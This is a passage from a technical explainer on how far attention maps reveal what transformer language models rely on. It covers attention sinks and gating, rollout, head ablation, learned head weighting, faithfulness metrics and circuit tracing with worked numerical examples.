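Here $W_\theta$ is a trained matrix and $\odot$ multiplies the two sets of numbers entry by entry. A gate near zero switches the head off. Across all layers, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The gate also improved the models. A 15-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. The gate added less than 2% to the running time. But each head needs its own gate. Rizwan and colleagues note that when all heads shared one gate, the first token still received 30.1% of the attention.

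Gated attention removes the attention sink, the most conspicuous false highlight in the map, but the weights still don't measure influence. A head can concentrate its weights on one content word while its gate is almost closed, and the word then has hardly any effect. The gate, rather than the sink's weight, now indicates whether the head did anything, and an ordinary attention map doesn't show the gate.

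It is also unclear how well the fix works on texts much longer than 128,000 tokens, the longest in which Qiu's team measured sinks. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, accepts a million tokens and uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers, but Rizwan and colleagues found no published measurements of its sinks. To develop a way of testing this, they trained four models of about a million parameters each. At that size the gate didn't have its usual effect, while changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink.

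That result is weak evidence against gating in large models, which Qiu and colleagues tested directly. But it suggests that a softmax alone isn't enough to produce a sink, and that training must also make it useful for heads to stay idle. This fits Ran-Milo's theorem, which applies to tasks that require a zero output. It also fits the finding in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that sinks develop during training and their position depends on the data and the objective.

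### Weights that carry the answer

A network can also use the pattern of its attention weights to pass on information. Suppose an attention layer always gives the most weight to the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one. Later layers can then tell the review's sentiment from the position of the largest weight and ignore what the word there means. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call this a combinatorial shortcut. It is possible because the query used to compute the weights may already reflect the whole text.

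To show that networks learn such codes, they trained a classifier on IMDB film reviews. Its query encoded the whole review, but the classifier could attend only to the first five tokens and to four extra tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which were the same in every review. The extra tokens carried no information about the film, so a layer that highlighted informative words should have mostly ignored them. The table shows how much attention the extra tokens received when the next layer just summed the weighted vectors.

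| Reviews | A | B | C | D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |

The network had learned to use "A" for positive reviews and the other three for negative ones. Bai and colleagues suggest that it learned this code because the word vector for "A" happens to lie slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for the other three lie slightly closer to "bad". When they replaced the addition with a more complex network that accounts for word order, the extra tokens still received 17.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 85.2% in negative ones.

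Unlike a sink, a token used in this way may have a large influence on the output. Removing "A" could well change the prediction, so the heatmap might pass an erasure test. But the reason for the prediction is whatever information the query took from the rest of the review, which the heatmap doesn't show.

The experiment made shortcuts unusually useful, since the first five tokens of a review seldom reveal its verdict. A second experiment by Bai and colleagues was more realistic. It used L2X, which learns to explain another model by selecting a few inputs, in this case ten words of a film review. To test the selection, they gave the original model only those words, and it made the same prediction as before for 89.2% of reviews. When they also gave L2X the model's original prediction, which ought to have helped, the figure fell to 48.8%. L2X now tended to choose words such as "and", probably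 because its choice of words could encode the prediction.

They tried two repairs. The first trains the later layers with random attention weights, then freezes them and trains only the attention layer. Because random weights reveal nothing about the label, the later layers never learn to read a code. The second repair gives each training example the importance

$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)}$$

where $y$ is the label and $m$ the pattern of weights. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90 out of 100 reviews with a certain pattern are. Each of those 90 counts as 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each of the 10 negative ones counts as 0.5/0.1, or 5. Both groups then add up to 50, so the pattern no longer helps to predict the label.

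In the IMDB classifier that adds up the weighted vectors, random training cut the extra tokens' share of attention to 6.9% for positive reviews and 20.6% for negative ones. Reweighting cut it to 6.5% and 6.7%. In the version that takes account of word order, reweighting left the share at 20.5% for positive reviews and 20.8% for negative ones. The share for positive reviews was slightly higher than before, but the large gap between the classes was gone, so the total share no longer indicates the label.

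With L2X, random training raised agreement on film reviews from 48.8% to 97.1%, and reweighting raised it to 94.3%. Neither method works in every case. On images of handwritten digits, random training reduced agreement from 94.9% to 66.3%, while reweighting raised it to 99.8%. Bai and colleagues think random training fails on the digits because a few random pixels, unlike a few random words, rarely reveal what the whole input is about.

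## What attention maps show in large language models

A large language model produces far more attention maps than the classifiers of 2019 did. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model by current standards, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so it computes 672 maps for every text. Because the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, the last row of each map is the natural one to read. That still leaves 672 rows, and above the first layer the weights apply to hidden states in which earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens.

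The maps also leave out much of the computation. Each layer adds its results to the vector that a position already holds, an arrangement called the residual connection. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the vector at one position after $L$ layers as

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector, $a^{(l)}$ is what the attention heads of layer $l$ add, and $m^{(l)}$ is what a feed-forward network adds after processing each position separately. Attention weights appear only inside the $a$ terms. A token's own vector can pass from the first layer to the last without appearing in any attention map, and a feed-forward network can amplify or cancel what attention added.

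### Combining many maps into one

The simplest summary averages the last row of each attention map over all heads and layers. Another takes the largest weight each token receives from any head in any layer. Both treat a weight in layer 20 as if it applied to the original token rather than to a mixture of information from several tokens.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tries to trace the mixtures back to the input. It first averages the heads in each layer to get one matrix $A^{(l)}$. To represent the residual connection, it averages that matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for each position keeping its own vector. Then it multiplies the results through the layers:

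$$R = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12\left(I + A^{(l)}\right)$$

Suppose a model with two layers and one head per layer reads "the film awful" from left to right. The first word can attend only to itself. The other weights that matter are these, again with invented numbers:

| Layer and position | the | film | awful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, at "film" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
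| Layer 1, at "awful" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2, at "awful" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Averaging with the identity turns the layer 2 row into 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. In layer 1, the row for "film" becomes 0.45, 0.55 and 0, and the row for "awful" becomes 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. "The" can reach the last position by three paths, one through each position in the middle. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, one multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths:

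$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.10 = 0.285$$

Doing the same for the other words gives the last row below.

| Method | the | film | awful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Rollout | 0.285 | 0.275 | 0.440 |

The average and the maximum rank "film" first, but rollout ranks it last. Layer 2 attends strongly to the position of "film", but rollout attributes nearly half of that position's content after layer 1 to "the". Rollout ranks "awful" first partly by assumption, since 0.25 of its 0.44 score comes from the two identity matrices, regardless of the attention weights.

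Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer encoder trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and compared the effects on the prediction with the attention scores. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout, but it was also 0.69 for the raw weights of the first layer, where little mixing has occurred. On DistilBERT they compared the scores with gradients instead, and rollout barely improved on the last layer's raw weights (0.13 against 0.09).

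Rollout has a further problem in models that generate text, as Abnar and Zuidema pointed out. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so rollout favours the start of the text, and any share that reaches the first token stays there. If every later position in a 32-layer model gave the first token 47% of its weight, rollout would leave only $(1 - 0.47/2)^{32}$, or about 0.02%, for all the other tokens together. That 47% is about the average that Qiu and colleagues measured before adding their gate. Abnar and Zuidema suggested correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to, but that wouldn't remove the effect of an attention sink.

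Rollout can lose information even without a sink. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) studied transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. They found that the largest total variation distance between any two rows of the rollout matrix shrank with depth. When this distance is close to zero, all rows are nearly identical, so rollout gives nearly the same heatmap for every position.

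Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, gives an example in which rollout erases the difference between two tokens in a single layer. If the tokens attend only to each other, averaging their attention weights with the identity matrix gives both of them the row 0.5, 0.5. In a real network their vectors would usually still differ, because each token keeps its own vector and adds a transformed copy of the other's. Rollout leaves out that transformation, so Biccari and colleagues warn against reading its scores as a faithful explanation of the whole model.

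### Agreement between models

Similar attention maps from different models reading the same text might suggest that the maps reveal something about how the models reach their answers. Chlenski and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with BoolQ, 3,270 passages that each come with a question to answer "true" or "false". They removed one sentence at a time from each prompt and recorded the change in log-odds, the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". They did this for eleven models. For five open ones (four sizes of Qwen 2.5, and Llama 3.1-8B), they also computed attention scores for every sentence.

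The table gives $r^2$, the squared correlation, for pairs of open models. The last column shows how well a score from one model predicts the effects of erasure in another.

| Score | Agreement, lowest | Median | Highest | Predicting erasure, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.747 | 0.904 | 0.984 | 0.005 |
| Maximum attention | 0.643 | 0.859 | 0.906 | 0.003 |
| Rollout | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.938 | 0.003 |
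| Erasure | 0.089 | 0.399 | 0.561 | 0.399 |

The models' attention scores are very similar, but the sentences that affect their answers differ a good deal. Measurement noise doesn't explain the disagreement over erasure, because agreement between repeated measurements was at least 0.913. When Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead of sentences, the median agreement on erasure across all eleven models fell from 0.451 to 0.168, while agreement on average attention was still 0.801.

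The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, separated true from false statements poorly, and its answers did not closely match any other model's. Yet its attention scores closely resembled those of the larger models, so much of what the scores measure must be a property of the text rather than of a model's decision. Some of the agreement between scores may even come from how they are calculated, since a sentence's score is the sum over its tokens and longer sentences will tend to score higher in every model.

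Rollout was also almost unrelated to average and maximum attention, the other two summaries computed from the same weights. Those two correlated with each other at an $r^2$ of about 0.67 to 0.96, but neither had an $r^2$ above 0.054 with rollout. This may be partly because rollout drifts towards the start of the text. In a large model, "the model attended to this sentence" therefore has no definite meaning without a description of how the maps were combined.

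The near-zero figures in the last column of the table are limited evidence against attention. Chlenski and colleagues define an erasure effect as positive if the sentence pushed the model towards "true" and negative if it pushed towards "false", but attention scores are never negative. Attention could be highest on the decisive sentence every time and still have an $r^2$ near zero if those sentences pushed towards "true" and "false" about equally often. The study is strong evidence that agreement between models doesn't validate an attention map, but weaker evidence that attention can't locate the sentences that matter.

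### Raising the attention on chosen words

A more direct test is to change the attention weights in a language model and see whether its behaviour changes as the maps suggest. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, from July 2026, did this with GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-3.2. The study starts from the observation that average attention to a word falls steeply with distance, and in GPT-2 it is 92% lower at 80 tokens than at 5.

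Articles, prepositions and punctuation might make up for this by relaying information across a sentence. Two experiments gave that idea some support. Replacing the prepositions before a word made OPT's predictions worse, and from a distance of about 30 tokens it usually worsened them more than replacing the same number of content words. Inserting commas between neighbouring content words, roughly where clauses might end, hurt predictions less than inserting random words, and in LLaMA-3B it improved the rank of the correct word.

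If these function words help because of the attention they receive, giving them more attention should help further. The intervention added a constant $\delta$ of up to 2 to the attention score of every function word, in every head and layer, before the softmax. With $\delta = 2$, average attention to function words five tokens away rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT (a 16% increase) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-1B (a 24% increase).

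The predicted benefit did not appear. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3B got worse by as much as 5 points, though this result rests on only two runs. The study's explanation is that function words contribute through the information their hidden states have gathered from the context. Adding a comma creates another hidden state, while extra attention only increases the weight on existing ones.

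That explanation is plausible, but the intervention may have been weaker than intended. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. For a function word's weight in a single head to rise by only 16 to 24%, function words would already have to hold about four-fifths of the attention, which seems unlikely in models with attention sinks. The increase was also checked only at a distance of five tokens, not at the 40 to 90 tokens where relaying should matter most.

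The study's last experiment is less convincing. Each prompt stated four facts about invented names, and the experiment tested whether the model ranked the right name above the three distractors, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance.

| Model | Fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
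| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

The study concludes that the fall in attention doesn't predict retrieval, and presents OPT's lead over LLaMA as its best evidence. But OPT's attention also fell least, and the three models rank in exactly the order that the fall in attention would predict. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but these figures don't count against one. Results within the two larger models support the study's conclusion better, because both models retrieved names more reliably at 80 tokens than at 10 even though attention had fallen. However, moving the target also changed the spacing between the facts, which could also have affected retrieval.

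### Removing whole heads

Researchers can also remove an attention head and measure how much worse the model performs. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this work in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. The usual method, zero ablation, sets a head's output to zero. In 2019 Michel and colleagues did this to BERT one head at a time, and Voita and colleagues trained a translation model to switch off unnecessary heads. Both groups found they could remove most heads with little loss in performance.

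A head's attention map was a poor guide to whether the model needed that head. Kadem and Zheng report that some heads with readable patterns were dispensable and some with obscure patterns were critical. A map shows where a head's weights fall, while removing the head tests what it adds to the vector. A head that puts most of its weight on an attention sink adds almost nothing.

Other heads have readable maps and also affect the model's output. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever came after it. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends to "Okafor" and makes it more likely to be the next word. Kadem and Zheng report that removing induction heads impaired models' ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt but left other abilities intact. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues (2023) traced a set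 of heads that complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a coat to" with "Anna". The maps of these heads are part of a good explanation because experiments have established what the heads do with the tokens they attend to.

A head may contribute to a model's output even if removing it has little effect. Other heads can duplicate its function, and some models have backup heads that become active only when another head is missing. A few heads suppress correct answers, and removing them improves performance. Importance also varies with the task, so a head that seems useless on one dataset can be essential on another.

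A large effect from setting a head's output to zero can also mislead, because the later layers may never have received a zero output from that head in training. Mean ablation reduces this problem by replacing the head's output with its average over many texts. Even without this problem, the result applies to the whole head and doesn't establish that the words with the largest weights in a particular text were the reasons for a particular output.

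### Learning which heads to trust

If some heads track influential words and others don't, averaging them all will bury the useful ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore give each head a coefficient and learn the coefficients from erasure. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of the prompt, such as a sentence or a token, by

$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,\alpha_{lh}(i)$$

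Here $\alpha_{lh}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to piece $i$ while the model generates the output, and $\theta_{lh}$ is the head's learned coefficient. Suppose one head gives two sentences weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. The second sentence has a slightly higher average, 0.40 to 0.35. If training gives the first head a coefficient of 2 and the second head a coefficient of 0, the first sentence scores much higher, 1.2 to 0.2.

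Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 example texts. For each text, they erased 32 random halves of the prompt, one at a time, by preventing every head from attending to the erased tokens. They then chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the probability of the original output, on a logit scale. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Explaining a new output then requires only the attention weights and takes less than half as long as a single run.

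They tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which summarised news articles and answered questions from documents, and on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, whose answers they traced back to its written reasoning. They measured how much the output's log-probability fell after they erased the five highest-scoring pieces of text, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over many random erasures.

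AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients on these measures. It did about as well as the strongest baseline, which fits a separate linear model for each output using at least 32 new erasures. Training AT2 takes about as much compute as explaining 2,000 outputs with that baseline. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions also worked well on the specific tasks.

Average attention did particularly badly on Phi. In one example, Phi correctly answered 21 yards when asked for the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. AT2 and the erasure baseline highlighted words related to this answer, while average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to discard irrelevant passages and had the model answer again. The answers improved more with AT2 than with average attention or 32 erasures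 per question.

AT2's results are the best evidence so far that attention weights in large language models contain usable information about influence. They are consistent with Chlenski's results, which tested only fixed recipes for combining the heads, because averaging can hide what a few informative heads contain. However, AT2 was both trained and tested using erasure, which gives it an advantage over gradients. Ordinary attention heatmaps also remain unreliable, because someone must first find out by intervention which heads to trust in each model.

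*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. It averages the attention from a stretch of generated text to an image region in each head, then uses these averages to predict the effect of blocking that region. A model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer gives 1,152 averages for each region.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) presents ExpNet, a small network that also learns how to combine attention heads, but is trained to predict which words people would mark as justifying a label. For each token, ExpNet reads 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one to and one from the [CLS] token, which BERT uses for classification, in each of the 12 heads. For two of the three tasks, a language model produced the training marks, though people marked the test texts. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time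 and tested it on the third. The table shows F1 scores for agreement with the human marks.

| Method | Film reviews | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

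ExpNet came first on all three tasks. On grammatical errors, however, every existing method did worse than choosing words at random, so beating them means little. The existing methods also had to mark a fixed number of words in every text, while ExpNet could mark any number. When Mihaila compared how well the methods ranked the words, which doesn't depend on the number marked, some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on two of the tasks.

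Agreement with human marks measures plausibility. Mihaila defends using this measure, arguing that erasure produces unnatural texts and that people in high-stakes settings need explanations they can understand. ExpNet's results suggest that attention weights help locate words people consider relevant, but not that BERT relied on those words.

### Scoring explanations of generated text

Comparisons like these depend on fair scoring, but a popular way of scoring explanations for text-generating models has a serious flaw. Instead of deleting words outright, it treats each word's importance score as the probability of keeping that word. It measures sufficiency when the important words tend to stay and comprehensiveness when they tend to go, and higher is better for both. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026)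 point out that an explanation method can raise its sufficiency score just by giving every word a higher importance score, because more of the text then remains.

On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and raw attention kept 17. As expected with more words kept, random scores got the better sufficiency score, 0.132 against 0.052.

Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

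$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 would keep 1.4 of three words on average. Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which keeps about one word on average and preserves their ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. For sufficiency, raw attention from the last layer averaged 0.49 and 0.46 on the two models, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores, and the best methods scored only about 0.01 higher than raw attention. For comprehensiveness, raw attention was no better than chance on one model (0.77 against 0.78) and barely better on the other (0.51 against 0.50). So attention seems to identify some words that help preserve the output, but removing the words with the most attention does about as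 much damage as removing words at random.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness, 0.92 and 0.52. It multiplies a measure of how well query and key match by the value vector and the gradient, much like the product of weight and gradient that did well in smaller models. No method was consistently best on sufficiency. The methods generally beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above one half, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain an output with a few words.

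Part of the difficulty is that erasing a word changes the attention weights as well as the content. Huang and Chan therefore also offer a version of their test that freezes the attention pattern from the original text, so that the output responds mainly to the words' content.

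## Holding attention constant to analyse a trained model

Huang and Chan froze the attention pattern to keep one side effect of erasure out of their test. Freezing also makes a trained model easier to analyse. With the weights held constant, an attention head only computes a weighted sum, so one can calculate exactly how much each position contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic developed this approach in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), using small transformers with attention layers but no feed-forward networks.

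### Why a frozen head is linear

Let $x_j$ be the vector at position $j$ when it enters the layer. Because the attention weights are plain numbers, the head's value matrix and its part of the output matrix can stand side by side:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The weights come from the same vectors. Before the softmax, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

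$$e_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

If the attention weights are frozen, doubling every input vector doubles the head's output. In an ordinary head, doubling the vectors also quadruples the scores, which changes the weights, so the output doesn't simply double. With the weights frozen, we can also calculate the contribution of each part of $x_j$ separately if $x_j$ is a sum, such as the token's starting vector plus what earlier layers added.

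Elhage and colleagues call $W_Q^\top W_K$ the query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$ the output-value circuit, which determines what a position adds to the output once the head attends to it. An attention map shows where the head attends but not what each position adds.

In a model with a single attention layer, freezing makes the scores for the next token a sum over the input tokens:

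$$\text{scores}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_O W^h_V W_E\, t_j$$

Here $t_j$ indicates which token is at position $j$, $W_E$ turns it into a vector, and $W_U$ turns a vector into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The first term depends only on the current token. Each other term is one token's contribution through one head, as in the sentiment score of the three-word review, except that each contribution is to tens of thousands of scores instead of one.

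In deeper models, information can pass through several heads in turn. If it passes through head 1 and then head 2, the pair acts like a single head whose attention map is the product of the two maps and whose output-value circuit is the product of the two circuits.

Separating a head's query-key and output-value circuits can explain mistakes that an attention map can't. Elhage and colleagues found that if one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because no part of the head depends on all three words together. The query-key circuit links "in" and "at" to "keep", and the output-value circuit makes "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever the head attends to "keep".

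Even this simple model is hard to take in. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the output-value circuit of one head expands into a table of 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand the model the way one might understand a large database, in that nothing about the procedure is mysterious but nobody can hold it all in mind.

### An induction head worked through

Induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, need at least two attention layers. In the simplest version, a head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the later position. In "Mrs Okafor", the position of "Okafor" then also carries the information that the previous token was "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head's query matches this information in the key at "Okafor", so the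 head attends to it.

This example uses invented numbers and the text "Mrs Okafor thanked Mrs", with a marker at the start. A match scores 5, the marker scores 2 and everything else scores 0. Attending to a token raises that token's logit by 5 times its attention weight. The table shows the induction head's weights at the last position, first for this text and then with "Dr" in place of the first "Mrs".

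| Position | Score | Weight | Score with "Dr" | Weight with "Dr" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 2 | 0.047 | 2 | 0.649 |
| Mrs (or Dr) | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.088 |
| Okafor | 5 | 0.935 | 0 | 0.088 |
| thanked | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.088 |
| Mrs | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.088 |

In the original text, the head raises the logit of "Okafor" by 0.935 × 5, or 4.67. With the attention weights frozen, all of this increase comes from the position of "Okafor" and none from the first "Mrs", so the analysis would predict that replacing the first "Mrs" makes no difference. When that word is replaced in the actual model, the match disappears, most of the weight moves to the opening marker, and the logit of "Okafor" rises by only 0.44. The sum of contributions is exact, but it omits the first "Mrs", which determined where the head attended.

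Elhage and colleagues similarly note that an induction head's attention map is informative by itself, but that someone who saw only the first-layer head's map would misjudge that head's role, because its main effect is on another head's attention. They add that gradients can miss the first "Mrs" as well. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, small changes to the keys hardly affect the weights, so the gradient is close to zero.

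The evidence for this mechanism is good in small models. The induction heads still worked when Elhage and colleagues gave them random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help. A later correction to one of their diagrams complicated the account, because two of the heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Attribution graphs and what they leave out

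Freezing attention isn't enough to make a full language model linear, because its feed-forward networks aren't linear either. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced those networks with a trained substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. It approximates their outputs using features, which are components that are inactive on most texts and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then froze the attention patterns and the numbers by which the model rescales its vectors. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ becomes

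$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every path between the two through output-value circuits and residual connections. The input to each feature is the sum of these effects. An attribution graph draws the features as nodes and the effects as arrows, leading from the prompt to the predicted token.

On the prompt in question, the linear version reproduces the original model's output exactly, but it does so with the help of error nodes, which, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. Without them, the best transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also changed features and compared the effects with the substitute model's predictions, which were reasonably good for effects a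 few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later.

The graphs don't show why the model attended where it did. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has arrows from "Sally" in the text to "Sally" in the output, so it shows that the model produced the name because the name was in the text, but not that the earlier "Aunt" mattered. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph likewise traces the letter back to option B without showing how the model picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues chose their main examples to avoid this problem, and wrote that in many other cases it made the graphs "essentially useless".

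Researchers also can't use a frozen graph to predict what would happen on another input, since a different prompt may produce a different attention pattern and so a different graph. They still use the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes circuit tracing with attention patterns fixed, and *DifFRACT* (2026) has extended it to an image generator.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

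Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to fill this gap four months later. Their method starts from the score formula above, in which the query vector and the key vector each appear once. If one writes both vectors as sums of features, the score breaks up into one term for each pair. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly adapted notation is

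$$e = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j\, s_{ij} + \text{remaining terms}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q f_i)\cdot(W_K f_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is at the query position, $z'_j$ is how active feature $j$ is at the key position, and $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the features' vectors. If the two activities are 2 and 3 and $s_{ij}$ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The remaining terms involve constants and, in Kamath's version, the part of each vector that the features don't reproduce. All the terms add up to the score exactly. But a hundred active features at each position make 10,000 pairs, so analysts examine only the largest terms.

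Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads to examine. They split the attention part of each arrow in the graph into one term per head:

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W^h_O W^h_V\, v_s\big)\; \alpha^h_{ts}$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the vectors of the source and target features. The attention weight is one factor in this term, and the others measure whether what the head copies matters to the target. To avoid tracing chains of heads across many layers, they extracted features at every layer with sparse autoencoders instead of using transcoders. The price is that effects passing through the feed-forward networks are no longer linear, so those parts of the graph may hold only for the prompt at hand.

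In the "Aunt Sally" example, a small set of heads carried the name to the end of the text. Feature pairs that matched any name raised these heads' attention scores, as did pairs that matched specifically the name of an aunt or uncle. The feature for an aunt's name was active at "Sally" because earlier heads had attended from "Sally" to "Aunt", mainly through pairs that link a first name to a title before it. This is the same induction mechanism, applied to concepts instead of exact tokens.

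To test the account, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally", in the relevant heads only. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence that the feature mattered, because the intervention changed only the match and not what the heads could copy from "Sally". However, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

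A second case shows that a model's answer can depend on which heads attend to a word. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. Much of the signal for both answers came from similar features at "banana", but different heads carried it. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set when it didn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

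The method has several limits, most of which Kamath and colleagues point out themselves:

- It explains a score, while the weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. One can inspect those too, but the method doesn't pick out the ones that mattered.
- Many models build word order into the queries and keys by rotating them, so position affects the score without appearing among the features.
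- Error nodes can hide a step. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to the option that carried a "correct answer" feature, but errors obscured how that feature arose.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a further problem when they used the method to study whole heads. One head attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs for individual years suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tested the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that the individual explanations had not revealed. Explaining why a head attended to a token in one text is therefore not enough to predict what it will do in another.

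The method can explain an attention map that looks meaningless. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". It did so because an earlier head had copied features for Zambia to the position of "a", and this head tends to link a place to something that doesn't belong with it. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

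Other groups explain attention scores in different ways. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the query-key space into a few interpretable parts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses a single run of the model to trace the signals that cause attention between two tokens, without building a substitute model.

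### Features spread across heads

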